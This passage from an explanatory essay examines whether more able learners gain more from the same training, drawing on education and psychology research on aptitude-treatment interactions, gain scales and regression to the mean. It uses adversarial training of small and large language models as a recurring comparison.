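# Do higher-ability learners gain more from the same training? Aptitude-treatment interactions and training in resistance to attack

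## What it means to gain more from the same training

An aptitude-treatment interaction occurs when the effect of a training method differs between learners of different aptitude. Aptitude here means any characteristic of a learner, measured before training, that may affect how much the learner gains from it, such as intelligence, knowledge of the subject, reading skill or motivation. In 1957 the psychologist Lee Cronbach proposed searching for such interactions, and researchers in education and psychotherapy have done so since. These interactions now matter in artificial intelligence too, because developers train models to withstand attack and more capable models may gain more from that training.

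Suppose a company gives its staff a one-hour class on fraudulent emails. Before the class, everyone sorts 50 emails into genuine and fraudulent, and afterwards they sort 50 new ones of the same difficulty. Some staff scored well on a reasoning test when they joined the company, and others scored badly. Did the high scorers gain more from the class?

Suppose a developer gives the same adversarial training to a small and a large language model built in the same way, with size standing in for aptitude. In adversarial training, the developer alters ordinary inputs until the model mishandles them, pairs each altered input with the response the model should have given, and trains the model further on those pairs. The developer then tests both models with new attacks. A common measure is the attack success rate, the share of cases a model handled correctly before an attack and wrongly after it.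 Researchers have run this comparison on real models.

"The same training" has to be defined carefully in both cases. A larger model uses more computation on every example, so a developer can give a large and a small model the same examples or the same amount of computation, but not both. The attacks have to match as well. The US standards agency NIST (2025) classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, among other things, and a model that faces a less capable attacker will look more robust regardless of how its training affected it.

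### Ending higher, improving more, learning faster

"Abler learners gain more" can mean that they score higher after training, improve more from pretest to posttest, or need fewer hours to reach a set score. People often offer evidence for one of these claims as if it supported another.

The easiest claim to establish is that abler learners score higher after training, but it shows very little about learning. If the email class taught nobody anything, the people who were best at spotting fraud beforehand would still be best afterwards. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, pooled 493 studies and found a correlation of 0.53 between what learners knew before instruction and what they knew after it. Prior knowledge correlated at −0.26 with the simple gain in score from before to after, and at −0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable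 from zero, with improvement measured against the room each learner had left to improve. Many researchers, including by their own account some of the team in earlier papers, had read correlations like the 0.53 as proof that knowledge helps people learn.

Physics teaching had shown much the same pattern two decades earlier. Hake (1998), in *Interactive-engagement versus traditional methods*, collected test scores from 62 introductory mechanics courses with 6,542 students. A course's average starting score correlated at +0.55 with its average final score, at −0.49 with the points gained, and at +0.02 with the points gained as a share of those available to gain. The correlation was therefore positive, negative or close to zero depending on how success was defined. These are averages of whole courses, so they don't show which students within a course gained most.

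Some of the swing is pure arithmetic. For a simple difference score, the correlation between starting score and gain is

(r·S2 − S1) / √(S1² + S2² − 2·r·S1·S2)

where r is the correlation between the two tests and S1 and S2 are the spreads (standard deviations) of scores before and after. Set r at 0.53 and let the spread stay the same, and the result is −0.48. To bring it up to zero, the spread of scores would have to grow to almost 1.9 times its original size. So a negative correlation with points gained is weak evidence that weaker learners learn better. It may owe a good deal to regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme scores to be less extreme on a second test because part of the first score was chance.

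Learners can differ in how quickly they improve as well as in how much they eventually gain. Smith and Sechrest (1991), in *Treatment of Aptitude × Treatment Interactions*, point out that two psychotherapies might bring patients to the same place and differ only in the dose required. Anyone who compared them after eight sessions of each would then mistake a difference in rate for a difference in final effect. Similarly, if the company stops the class after an hour, it may find a gap between good and poor reasoners that three more hours would have closed. For AI models, the corresponding property is sample efficiency, meaning how few training examples a model needs to reach a given level.

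### General ability and prior knowledge

"Abler" is ambiguous too. It can mean having more general ability, which intelligence tests measure, or more prior knowledge of the subject when training starts. A help-desk worker of average intelligence who has dealt with hundreds of scams has more prior knowledge than a bright new recruit who has never looked closely at a web address, but less general ability.

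General ability and prior knowledge tend to go together, since people who learn easily have usually learned more, but prior knowledge also predicts final scores in its own right. In the 45 studies where Simonsmeier and colleagues could control for intelligence, doing so reduced the correlation between earlier and later knowledge only from 0.52 to 0.48. This is partly why prior knowledge is an attractive explanation, since it can be taught and might help a learner with modest general ability narrow the gap.

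Prior knowledge can also hinder learning, which is harder to imagine of general ability. Children who have thoroughly mastered whole numbers carry over habits that don't work with fractions. An employee who learned years ago that fraudulent emails are full of spelling mistakes may trust one that is perfectly spelled. Simonsmeier and colleagues list about as many ways that prior knowledge hinders learning as ways that it helps. The correlations they collected between prior knowledge and improvement vary so widely that they estimate a new study could plausibly find one anywhere from −0.69 to +0.62.

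Prior knowledge and learning ability are harder to separate in AI models, and comparing models by size alone mixes them. A larger model has usually learned more from its original training data, quite possibly including descriptions of the attacks in question, and it may also need fewer examples to learn new patterns.

### The interaction as an equation

To find out whether the benefit of a method depends on aptitude, researchers usually fit an equation that predicts each learner's score after training:

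Y = b0 + b1·A + b2·T + b3·A·T

Y is the score, A is aptitude, and T is the method, coded 1 for the new class and 0 for the alternative, which might be an older class or no class. *A Primer on Interaction Effects in Multiple Linear Regression* (Preacher, 2010) gives the general form of the equation, which includes an error term for the part of Y that the other terms don't predict.

For learners under method 0, everything containing T drops out, leaving Y = b0 + b1·A. For learners under method 1 the equation becomes Y = (b0 + b2) + (b1 + b3)·A. Subtract one from the other and the advantage of method 1, for a learner of aptitude A, is

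b2 + b3·A

b3 is how much the benefit of method 1 over method 0 changes with each additional unit of aptitude. If it is positive, abler learners gain more from method 1, and if it is negative, they gain less. If it is zero, everyone gains the same amount, even when b1 is large, because b1 is only how much scores under method 0 rise with aptitude.

The advantage of method 1 disappears at the crossover point, A = −b2/b3, where b2 + b3·A = 0. If this point lies outside the range of aptitude among the actual learners, the same method is better for all of them and only the size of the benefit varies. Statisticians call this an ordinal interaction, and the company can give everybody the better class. If the point lies inside the range, each method is better for some learners. This is a crossover (or disordinal) interaction, and it is a reason to run two classes. If method 0 is no training at all,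 a crossover means that the training makes some people worse.

In *Beyond linear regression* (2025), Edelsbrunner, Tetzlaff and colleagues reanalysed an experiment with 593 fifth- and sixth-graders. Half the pupils in each class received explicit lessons on designing a fair experiment, in which only one thing changes at a time. The other half explored on their own. With scores and aptitudes all in standard deviations, b2 was 0.41, and b3 for reasoning ability was 0.11. The advantage of the lessons over exploring alone was therefore about 0.52 standard deviations for a pupil one standard deviation above average in reasoning and 0.30 for a pupil one below, other things being average. The crossover point is −0.41/0.11, or about 3.7 standard deviations below the mean. Practically no pupils score that low, so explicit lessons were the better choice for nearly everyone, even though good reasoners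 gained more from them.

For prior knowledge, the estimate of b3 was −0.09, too small to distinguish from zero, while b1 was 0.68. Pupils who started ahead finished well ahead, but the lessons helped them, if anything, slightly less than other pupils. One might conclude that abler pupils in the same classrooms gained more, or that they didn't, depending on which aptitude "abler" refers to.

Neither coefficient is firm evidence on its own, and the one for reasoning only just passed the usual test of significance. When the team refitted the model with a Bayesian method, which combines the data with prior expectations, the estimate for reasoning fell to 0.08, with a plausible range from −0.02 to 0.19. When pupils were grouped by similar profiles, the lessons had no visible effect on those who were low on every aptitude or high on every aptitude, but a clear effect on those in between. A straight-line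 equation cannot represent that pattern. It also works poorly when a test is too easy, because learners who reach the top of the scale cannot score any higher, and the flattened line can create an interaction or hide one. *Interacting With Curves*, a methodological article on this problem, reports that where the true relationships are curved, the standard equation can every time detect an interaction that isn't there, or reliably give an effect the wrong sign.

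Interactions are also hard to detect. Schweizer and Köppel (2025), in *In Search of the Lost Interaction*, cite a survey of replication attempts in which 8 of 41 interaction effects held up, compared with 48 of 90 other effects. They also report a calculation that a study needs 256 participants for an 80% chance of detecting a crossover of typical size, and 5,575 for an interaction in which a benefit only shrinks for some people. Those figures depend on assumptions about what is typical, which Schweizer and Köppel think may be too pessimistic. Even so, a class of forty is unlikely to settle the company's question.

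Locating the crossover point also takes a large sample, more than 500 people according to the simulations in *Confidence intervals for distinguishing ordinal and disordinal interactions in multiple regression* (2015). The point may also lie just outside the group studied. In Smith and Sechrest's example, two therapies work equally well when therapists have two years' experience, but one works better when they have four. If the lines were extended back to complete beginners, the other therapy might well work better.

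### Four ways to measure a gain

All this assumes that the score is a sensible scale for comparing gains. Suppose two employees take the email class, and learner 1 goes from 60% correct to 80% while learner 2 goes from 90% to 96%. Learner 1 gained more percentage points (20 versus 6), but learner 2 eliminated a larger share of their errors (60% versus 50%), so who gained more depends on the scale.

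Raw gain is the score after training minus the score before. Learner 1 gained 20 points and learner 2 gained 6.

Normalised gain is raw gain divided by the largest gain the test still allowed. Learner 1 could have gained 40 points and gained 20, a normalised gain of 0.5. Learner 2 could have gained 10 and gained 6, a normalised gain of 0.6. In other words, learner 1 eliminated half of their errors and learner 2 eliminated 60%.

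Log-odds are the logarithm of the odds, which are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. Learner 1's odds rise from 60 to 40, or 1.5, to 80 to 20, or 4. Learner 2's odds rise from 9 to 24. Both learners have multiplied their odds by 2.67, so both have gained 0.98 in log-odds, using natural logarithms.

| Measure | Learner 1 (60% to 80%) | Learner 2 (90% to 96%) | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
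| Raw gain | 20 points | 6 points | Learner 1 |
| Normalised gain | 0.5 | 0.6 | Learner 2 |
| Log-odds gain | 0.98 | 0.98 | Equal |

Time to criterion is the amount of training a learner needs to reach a set level. It cannot be calculated from the two tests alone, because it also depends on the effect of further training. Suppose each repetition of the class added another 0.98 in log-odds. Learner 2 reaches 96% after one class, and learner 1 would need about 2.8. Both would then be learning at the same rate, but learner 1 would take nearly three times as long solely because of a lower starting point. If the company had set the level at 80%, learner 2 would have needed no class.

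As with human learners, which model gains more from training can depend on how the gain is measured. If adversarial training cuts the attack success rate from 40% to 20% on a small model and from 10% to 4% on a large one, the small model improves more in percentage points (20 versus 6) but less in proportion to its starting rate (50% versus 60%). Measured by the odds of a successful attack, the two improve equally, since the odds fall by 62.5% in both.

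*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) revives an argument that the psychologist Geoff Loftus made in 1978. Rescaling the outcome while keeping every score in the same order can remove an interaction that doesn't cross, but not one that does. In the paper's example of a 100 km drive, going 10 km/h faster saves 30 minutes for a driver starting at 40 km/h, but about 14 minutes for one starting at 60 km/h. In the email example, both learners improved and neither overtook the other, so the difference between their gains is removable, and log-odds are one scale that removes it. Had learner 1 finished above learner 2, learner 1 would have gained more on any scale that kept the scores in order.

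The right measure depends on the purpose of the comparison. A company that wants fewer clicks on fraudulent links should care about raw gain, since learner 1 now makes 20 fewer mistakes per hundred emails and learner 2 only 6 fewer. Normalised gain allows for the limited room to improve at the top of the scale, but it can overstate the progress of learners who start high. Simonsmeier and colleagues point out that going from 0% to 50% and going from 80% to 90% both count as 0.5, though the first learner has gained five times as much. Log-odds gain makes sense if we assume that training multiplies a learner's odds of success, but it is very sensitive to single mistakes near the top of the scale. On a 50-message test after training, one more mistake would lower learner 2's log-odds gain by 0.43 and learner 1's by only 0.12. At a perfect score, the log-odds are infinite.

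People who disagree about who benefits from training are therefore sometimes using different measures, but some of the disagreements are real. There are four positions. The first, magnification, is that learners who start higher gain more, so the gap widens. The second, compensation, is that learners who start lower gain more, so the gap narrows. The third is that learners differ a good deal in where they start but much less in how fast they improve, so the same amount of practice helps them about equally. The fourth is that there is no general answer, because which learners gain more depends on the teaching method.

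## The case that abler learners gain more

Learning a new skill takes attention, memory and reasoning, which are largely what ability tests measure, so we might expect abler people to gain more from the same class. Psychologists call this effect magnification and have proposed three mechanisms for it. Abler learners may have more working memory free for applying a new strategy, they may have more knowledge to connect new facts to, or their early gains may make later ones easier.

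### Spare capacity and existing knowledge

Working memory holds the information a person is using at the moment. Its capacity is small, and using a new strategy takes up some of it. Suppose the email class teaches staff to compare the address a link displays with the address it leads to. Someone trying this for the first time has to remember the rule, find both addresses, hold one in mind while inspecting the other, and still follow what the message is asking for. An employee with spare capacity can do all of this, but one who is already working hard just to read the message will skip a step or abandon the rule, and so gain little from the class even if they understood it.

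Karbach and Unger (2014), in *Executive control training from middle childhood to adolescence*, give the general version of this argument. People who already perform well have more efficient mental resources for learning and using new strategies, so scores before training should correlate positively with gains. If capacity limits learning, the advantage should also be largest while the strategy is new and shrink once practice has made it automatic.

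Existing knowledge also helps, because a new fact is easier to understand and recall when it connects to something the learner already knows. For example, a reader can often guess what an unknown word means if the rest of the sentence is familiar, but guessing is much harder when the sentence contains three unknown words. Knowledge therefore speeds up further learning, as Stanovich (1986) argues in *Matthew effects in reading*, a review of why children's reading skills diverge.

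Stanovich doesn't think knowledge accounts for the whole advantage. In research he cites, the ability to work out the meaning of unknown words from unfamiliar passages correlated at 0.65 with reading comprehension, and better readers were better at it even when the researchers controlled for differences in knowledge. So knowledge and the ability to infer meanings both seem to matter, at least for vocabulary. But it would be wrong to assume that prior knowledge usually helps people learn more, because a large meta-analysis by Simonsmeier and colleagues found almost no average relationship between prior knowledge and improvement.

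### Compounding

In 1968 the sociologist Robert Merton used a verse from the Gospel of Matthew, in which those who already have are given more, to describe how famous scientists get more credit than obscure ones. Walberg and Tsai applied the idea to education in 1983, with findings that people with good early educational experiences made more efficient use of later ones. In education, a Matthew effect is magnification that compounds, because each gain makes the next one easier.

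Stanovich's account of reading is the best-known example. Children first have to discover that letters stand for sounds, and those who can pick out the separate sounds in spoken words discover this sooner. They can then decode unfamiliar words without help, so they read more. With practice they recognise words automatically, which frees their attention for meaning. Reading also teaches them new words, since children seem to learn most of their vocabulary from context rather than from lessons. A bigger vocabulary makes reading easier, so they read even more.

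The same loop works against a child who starts slowly. Recognising each word uses up attention the child needs for comprehension. Teachers often hand the child texts that are too hard, and reading becomes unrewarding, so the child avoids it. Vocabulary then grows more slowly, which makes later texts even harder.

The loop depends on large differences in how much children read, and these exist. Stanovich cites a study of first-grade classrooms in which, in January, children in the ablest groups read an average of 51.9 words per session and children in the least able groups read 11.5. By April the figures were 81.4 and 31.6. In another first-grade sample, one child read 16 words in a week of group sessions and another read 1,933. For the middle grades, two researchers guessed that the least motivated children might read 100,000 words a year in school, average children a million, and the keenest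 ten million or more.

Between January and April, the gap between the ablest and weakest first graders grew from about 40 words to about 50, but the ratio of their scores fell from 4.5 to 2.6. The ablest children gained more words, but the weakest improved far more in proportion to their January scores.

The effect of compounding depends heavily on how the gap between learners is measured. Suppose a child who reads well knows 3,000 words, a weaker reader knows 2,000, and both vocabularies grow by 10% a year. After five years the children know about 4,830 and 3,220 words. The gap has grown from 1,000 words to about 1,610, but the better reader still knows 1.5 times as many words. Stanovich's loop implies that the growth rates differ too. If the better reader's vocabulary grows by 12% a year and the weaker reader's by 8%, the gap after five years is about 2,350 words and the ratio has risen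 to 1.8. Equal percentage growth is therefore enough to widen the raw gap, but Stanovich's loop should also increase the ratio.

A bigger problem with using this as evidence about training is that the children don't get the same training. In Stanovich's account, good readers pull ahead largely because they read more. They choose friends who read, ask for books as presents, and have parents who notice that books keep them happy. They also tend to have abler classmates, which seems to help. In an Australian study of more than 500 children, the average skill of a school's new pupils at separating speech sounds explained 9% of the variation in reading after a year, beyond what 39 measures of each child's own abilities and home explained. This shows how a small early lead could become a large one over ten years of school, but not that two children who read the same book get different amounts out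 of it. Only the parts of the argument about knowledge and efficiency are relevant to that.

Stanovich himself called many of his hypotheses quite tentative.

### Tests of the Matthew effect

Researchers have since followed children over several years to see whether the gap widens. Because these studies measure gains, they are more relevant than most of the evidence in this area. Pfost, Hattie and colleagues (2014), in *Individual Differences in Reading Development*, reviewed 25 years of such studies and found no strong support for a general pattern of either widening or narrowing. In the studies that reported it, the correlation between children's starting level and their rate of growth averaged −0.214, so those who started lower tended to grow slightly faster.

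According to Scammacca (2014), in *A Review of Individual Differences in Reading Development*, the review covered 28 studies of children in grades 1 to 6, with 78 separate results. The most common pattern was a narrowing gap, though not by a statistically significant margin. Edublox, a tutoring company, counts 33 results with narrowing, 20 with a stable gap, 6 in which the gap first grew and then shrank, and only 18 with widening, an effect that many people in education treat as established.

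However, flaws in the tests probably account for some of the narrowing. Less precise tests showed the gap closing more often, while more precise tests tended to show a stable or widening gap. Scammacca explains that regression to the mean could produce this pattern, since it is strongest when a test is imprecise. Tests with floor or ceiling effects, where many children score near the bottom or top of the scale, also showed narrowing much more often. If a test has only 26 letters to name, children who know them all in September cannot improve their scores, so the gap narrows as the others learn.

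Pfost and colleagues found that Matthew effects were more likely on tests of vocabulary, decoding efficiency and overall reading, provided the tests were precise enough. The vocabulary finding fits the theory reasonably well, because there is no practical limit to how many words a child can learn. But Scammacca notes that very few of the results came from vocabulary tests, so they are weak evidence about vocabulary in particular. *The Influence of Reading on Vocabulary Growth* (2015) makes a case for a Matthew effect in vocabulary, using tests given to the same children in kindergarten and in fourth, eighth and tenth grade. Later findings on school achievement more broadly are also mixed. Among the abstracts collected in NIFDI's *What are these Matthew effects*, a German study from 2020 found that achievement gaps narrowed, while another study found that they widened in mathematics.

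Better data of the same kind might not settle the matter, because the answer also depends on the scale used to measure gains. *In search of Matthew effects in reading* points out that existing literacy tests only rank children, so we can't tell from the scores whether a rise from 20 to 30 is a larger improvement than a rise from 60 to 70.

### General ability and final scores in job training

Schmidt and Hunter (1998), in *The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology*, reviewed 85 years of research for employers on who does well in training and called general ability the best available predictor of job-related learning. They estimated that it correlates 0.56 with success in training, so a trainee one standard deviation above average in ability would be expected to finish 0.56 standard deviations above average in training. Cucina and Hayes (2023), in *Rumors of general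 mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, discuss this estimate in detail.

Nobody observed a correlation that high directly. Schmidt and Hunter's estimates include corrections for two things that lower correlations in practice. One is measurement error in the outcome. The other is range restriction, which arises because employers don't hire at random. If a firm takes only applicants with high scores, the people it hires will differ little in ability, and ability will seem to matter less among them than it would among everyone who applied. The usual correction is

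r_c = r·U / √(1 + r²·(U² − 1))

where r is the correlation among the people hired and U is the spread of ability among applicants divided by the spread among those hired. The result depends heavily on U, which researchers often have to guess. Hunter's analysis, on which the 0.56 rests, took the spread among workers to be 0.67 of the spread in the whole workforce, making U about 1.49. An observed correlation of 0.30 then becomes 0.42. Had the ratio been 0.9, the same 0.30 would have become only 0.33.

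Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, argued that researchers had been overcorrecting for range restriction for decades, and concluded that tests predict performance considerably less well than the field had believed. *Revisiting the design of selection systems in light of new findings* explains that only a small subset of studies report how restricted their samples were, and that meta-analysts had applied an average from those few to all the rest. The estimated correlation between general ability and job performance fell from 0.51 to 0.31, and then to 0.23 in later work by the same team. In *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, a reply to critics, they still endorse correction whenever researchers have the information to do it properly.

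Cucina and Hayes object that the old correction was defensible for the test in question, because state employment offices used that test to advise unemployed people from across the workforce. They also object to judging ability tests by supervisors' ratings, which may miss much of what an employee knows. For training, they point to estimates that used other corrections, including 0.546 from 26,097 people at ten US Navy schools and 0.44 for the final grades of 224,048 military trainees. The second estimate rises to 0.49 after allowing for unreliable grading (0.44/√0.80). So the drop from 0.51 to 0.23 in the estimate for job performance probably shouldn't be carried over to training, where a correlation between 0.4 and 0.6 still looks reasonable.

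But all of these are correlations with final level, which can be high even when abler people gain no more than others. The correlation between ability and the gain itself is

(r2·S2 − r1·S1) / √(S1² + S2² − 2·r12·S1·S2)

where r1 and r2 are the correlations of ability with scores before and after training, S1 and S2 are the spreads of those scores, and r12 is the correlation between the two sets of scores. Fix r2 at 0.56, and set r12 at 0.5 wherever there is any spread beforehand. The answer can still be almost anything:

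| Before training | Spread of scores afterwards | Correlation of ability with gain |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows anything, so all score the same | Any | 0.56 |
| Ability correlates with scores at 0.40 | Unchanged | 0.16 |
| Ability correlates with scores at 0.56 | Unchanged | 0 |
| Ability correlates with scores at 0.56 | Shrinks by 30% | −0.19 |

A defender of magnification can reply that the top row is the realistic one, because if new trainees all start from nothing, the final score is the gain. Schmidt and Hunter were writing largely about people hired without experience, and Cucina and Hayes found that most of the jobs behind the 0.56 were entry-level, with only 4% of the studies covering jobs that required a degree. This makes the evidence better than it first appears, but few trainees start from nothing. Someone who reads fluently and is good at arithmetic begins a course for clerks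 or mechanics well ahead, and without a test on the first day, we can't tell how much of the final difference was already there.

### Time to learn eight military tasks

In October 1966, under Project 100,000, the US Department of Defense lowered its entry standards to the legal minimum, the tenth percentile on the Armed Forces Qualification Test. Army instructors were about to get many more recruits with low scores, which gave the Army a practical reason to look more closely at how aptitude affects training. Fox, Taylor and Caylor (1969), in *Aptitude Level and the Acquisition of Skills and Knowledges*, took 183 recruits from three bands of that test (percentiles 90–99, 45–55 and 10–21) and trained them one at a time on a mixture of eight tasks, ranging from watching for a signal to plotting the position of enemy aircraft.

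The researchers designed the teaching to give low scorers the best possible chance. They used slides, video and simple language, and an instructor sat with each recruit to answer questions and correct mistakes. On most tasks, training continued until the recruit reached a set standard or ran out of trials, so the main measure was how long the recruit took to reach that standard.

Depending on the task, recruits in the low group needed two to four times as much training time as those in the high group, and two to five times as many trials. In one task, recruits had three minutes to study 26 map symbols before each test. Everyone in the high group had learned all 26 by the third trial, compared with 63% of the middle group and 12% of the low group. Five of the 25 recruits in the low group still hadn't learned them after twelve trials. In the aircraft task, the high group needed 1.3 trials on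 average and the low group 5.2. The low group's figure is too low, because six of the 24 recruits never reached the standard and the researchers scored them as if they had reached it on the tenth and last trial.

Time to criterion can mislead when learners start with different amounts of experience, as it did for the two employees in the email class. That is mostly not a problem here, because a pretest confirmed that the recruits had no experience with the map symbols, and none reported any with the rifle they learned to assemble. So the high group did learn faster, but it is harder to say why, because the groups also differed in schooling. In the high group, 94% read at or above a twelfth-grade level, while reading levels in the low group ranged from zero to eleventh grade.

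The study gives less support to magnification in how much recruits eventually gained than in how fast they learned. In most of the tasks, the gap between the groups was largest in the first few trials and then shrank. Recruits in the low group were much slower than the others at assembling the rifle at first, and they improved more with practice, but they were still slower on the eleventh trial. All three groups ended up at the same level on some tasks, but on others they seemed to be levelling off at different ones. After one trial of the map-symbol training, abler recruits had gained far more, but by the twelfth, most recruits had gained the same 26 symbols.

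Two older Army studies that Fox and colleagues describe show the same thing on a larger scale. In one, on tank training, high-aptitude trainees given half the standard time matched or outperformed low-aptitude trainees given three times the standard time on most of the skills tested. In the other, from 1956, high-aptitude trainees generally did as well after four weeks of training as after eight, while everyone else did better after eight.

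The low group also varied a lot, and on almost every task a few of its members learned as quickly as recruits in the middle and high groups. In a 34-step procedure for preparing a missile, the low group needed at least four times as long as the high group. The researchers finished that task with a surprise trial without the written checklist. The low-aptitude recruits who had reached the standard did at least as well on this trial as anyone else, and their performance dropped less. Fox and colleagues suspected that these recruits had relied less on the checklist and memorised more.

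### Mnemonic training

The clearest evidence that abler learners gain more from the same instruction comes from training in the method of loci, an old technique for remembering lists. The learner memorises a familiar route, turns each word into a vivid image, and places the images at successive points on the route. To recall the list, the learner imagines walking the route and retrieves the images. The method works very well but is demanding, because the learner has to keep track of the place on the route, invent an image and fix it there before the next word arrives.

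In the late 1980s the psychologists Reinhold Kliegl, Jacqui Smith and Paul Baltes taught the method to younger and older adults. Both groups improved, but the younger adults, who had better memories to begin with, improved more, so the training widened the gap between them. Karbach and Unger cite several other experiments and a meta-analysis in which memory strategies had this effect.

These experiments measured gains and avoided several of the problems above. Everyone received the same instruction. Because the researchers grouped people by age rather than by their first scores, regression to the mean cannot explain the result. A long enough list also leaves plenty of room for scores to rise. The units are still a problem, since the gap in words could widen even if both groups had multiplied their scores by the same factor. But the number of words remembered is what most people would want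 memory training to improve.

Age is also a rough stand-in for ability. Older adults tend to be slower and to have less working memory, but they usually know at least as many words as younger adults. The result therefore supports the spare-capacity mechanism better than the knowledge-based one.

It doesn't support the simplest form of that mechanism, however. If the technique were hard only while it was new, the gap should have closed with practice, as it did for the recruits. But in one experiment that Karbach and Unger describe, with children, younger adults and older adults, the first instructions in the method narrowed the differences and further training widened them. The results may differ because the recruits were practising fixed material, the same 26 symbols or the same rifle, which they could eventually handle without much thought. Someone using the method of loci has to invent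 new images for every new list, so the task stays demanding however long they practise. If so, abler learners would keep an advantage in skills that need fresh thinking each time and lose it in skills that become routine. This is only a guess, because the experiments weren't designed to test it.

Magnification also seems to depend on the type of training. Karbach and Unger found it more often when researchers taught a strategy, and found compensation more often when people simply practised basic mental operations such as switching between tasks.

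### Why universal programmes may widen gaps

Stephen Ceci and Paul Papierno examined what magnification would mean for public policy in *The rhetoric and reality of gap closing* (2005). Governments often justify educational programmes by promising to close the gap between disadvantaged children and the rest. Ceci and Papierno argue that many programmes that help disadvantaged children will widen the gap if they are available to all children, because advantaged children gain even more.

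Suppose a reading programme raises disadvantaged children's scores by 10 points and other children's by 14. The programme narrows the gap by 10 points if only disadvantaged children receive it, but widens the gap by 4 if all children do. An evaluation of the targeted version would find that it narrowed the gap, but would not show that the gap would widen if the government extended the programme to every school.

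This argument is about gains, and Ceci and Papierno say the pattern appears in many areas. It is weaker as evidence about learning, because a programme open to everyone is not necessarily the same training for everyone. Advantaged families may hear about it sooner, attend more of it or practise more at home, and the gap would then widen even if every child learned the same amount per hour. The cause may not matter much to a government that only wants to predict the gap, but it matters a great deal to one deciding what to do about it. Extra hours for disadvantaged children would fix a difference in attendance, but might only partly make up for a difference in how much children learn per hour.

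A wider gap also doesn't mean that anyone is worse off. In the example, disadvantaged children gain 10 points whether the programme is open to everyone or only to them. Restricting it to them closes the gap only because the other children miss out on a 14-point gain.

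## The case that weaker learners gain more

Compensation, in which weaker learners gain more, can occur when a class teaches something that stronger learners already know. In the email class, an employee who already checks whether a link leads to the address it displays gains nothing from that part of the lesson, while a colleague who has never thought to check may stop falling for a whole category of fraud.

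### Missing skills and room to improve

Traut, Guild and Munakata (2021), in *Why Does Cognitive Training Yield Inconsistent Benefits?*, apply this idea to exercises for basic mental abilities such as working memory. Doing well on these exercises takes certain component skills. For instance, grouping digits in threes makes it easier to repeat a long string of them. Weak performers can learn these skills during training, whereas strong performers already have them and so have less to gain.

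According to the disuse hypothesis, some older people perform badly because they make poor use of abilities they still have. Training would help them use those abilities better, but do little for people who already use theirs well. Smoleń, Jastrzebski and colleagues (2018), in *Most evidence for the compensation account of cognitive training is unreliable*, count this hypothesis as one form of compensation.

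Strong performers may also have little room to improve. An employee who catches nearly every fraudulent email in real life has little left to learn, which is a reason to expect weaker people to learn more. But the data can look identical when the test is simply too easy, which is a fault in the measurement and no reason to expect weaker people to learn more. An employee who gets 50 out of 50 on an easy test may have plenty left to learn about better forgeries, but the score cannot rise to reflect it.

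### Starting level and gain in 25 papers

Traut and colleagues collected the evidence on whether people who start lower gain more from cognitive training. They screened about 9,000 search results from 1980 to 2018 and kept 25 papers, which contained 82 correlations between people's starting level in the trained ability and their gain in it.

The mean correlation was −0.42, with a confidence interval from −0.58 to −0.23, so people who started lower tended to gain more. This was converted from −0.449 (−0.661 to −0.237) on the Fisher z scale, which makes correlations easier to average. Traut and colleagues concluded that cognitive training should probably target weaker performers.

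However, the results varied widely. An estimated 91% of the variation between them (I²) was not due to sampling error. Roughly one correlation in five was positive. In one study of 76 people, the correlations ran from −0.47 to 0.40 depending on which score the researchers used.

Traut and colleagues had hoped to find out whether the type of training explains this variation, as Karbach and Unger's contrast between taught strategies and simple practice would suggest. But only 3 of the 25 papers trained episodic memory (memory for specific facts and events), and all 3 did so by teaching strategies. The other 22 trained mental control, all through practice. The researchers therefore couldn't separate the effect of the ability trained from the effect of the teaching method. The three memory papers showed a stronger tendency towards compensation than the rest, contrary to what the experiments with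 the method of loci would suggest, but three papers were too few to say much about either effect.

### Instruction and practice in one memory experiment

One of the three papers, *Training-induced compensation versus magnification of individual differences in memory performance* (Lövdén, Brehmer and colleagues, 2012), covers the experiment mentioned earlier, in which the first instructions narrowed differences in memory and further training widened them. Lövdén and colleagues were dissatisfied with both accounts because neither specifies when it should apply, so researchers can always pick whichever one fits their results.

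Lövdén and colleagues proposed that instruction mostly helps people make better use of the abilities they have, so it should help least those who already use them well. Long practice, they proposed, extends the abilities themselves. It should most help people with strong abilities, who presumably got them partly because their abilities develop readily. The researchers tested these ideas on data from an earlier experiment whose average results by age group they already knew, so this was a less severe test than predicting new data.

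The experiment involved 50 children aged 9 to 12, 29 adults in their early twenties and 29 adults aged 65 to 78. Participants saw the name of a place in a city, such as a bakery, then heard a word and had ten seconds to memorise the pair. Each list had 16 pairs. After a first test, instructors spent two sessions teaching participants to imagine the place and the word interacting, and tested them again. Three to seven practice sessions followed, in which a computer adjusted the time per word to keep each person at about 10 correct answers out of 16. The final score combined the number of words recalled with the time allowed.

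The correlation between starting level and the gain from instruction was −0.85 in children, −0.99 in younger adults and −0.90 in older adults. Instruction also brought the age groups closer together. Older adults started lowest and gained 5.4 points on average, while younger adults started far ahead and gained 2.0.

Between the first test and the end of practice, the standard deviation of scores rose from 3.4 to 8.2 in children and from 2.8 to 8.2 in younger adults, but barely changed in older adults. Lövdén and colleagues interpret this as magnification, but a wider spread doesn't show that the people who started ahead gained more. Starting level correlated with the gain from practice at 0.33 in children and −0.02 in younger adults, so the younger adults' first scores didn't predict how much they would gain.

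### Noise in the first score

Nearly all the other correlations in the meta-analysis have a more basic problem, regression to the mean, which can produce a negative correlation even when everyone learns the same amount.

Suppose the company's staff can truly detect 70% of fraudulent emails on average, with a standard deviation of 9 percentage points between people. With only 50 emails in the test, luck shifts a typical score by about 6 points up or down. Employees who score 56% have been a little unlucky on average, and their true rate is about 61%. Those who score 84% have been lucky on average, and their true rate is about 79%. If everyone then takes a class that adds exactly 10 points, the low scorers will average 71% on the second test and the high scorers 89%. The low scorers will appear to have gained 15 points, three times the high scorers' apparent gain of 5.

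The size of the effect is easy to derive. Write a person's first score as O1 = V + e1, where V is true ability and e1 is luck. If everyone truly gains the same amount c, the second score is O2 = V + c + e2, and the observed gain is

D = O2 − O1 = c + e2 − e1

True ability has cancelled out, but the luck in the first test has not. It enters the first score with a plus sign and the gain with a minus sign, so good luck on the first test raises the starting score and lowers the gain by the same amount. Since luck is unrelated to ability and to luck on the second test, the covariance between the first score and the gain is

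cov(O1, D) = −var(e1)

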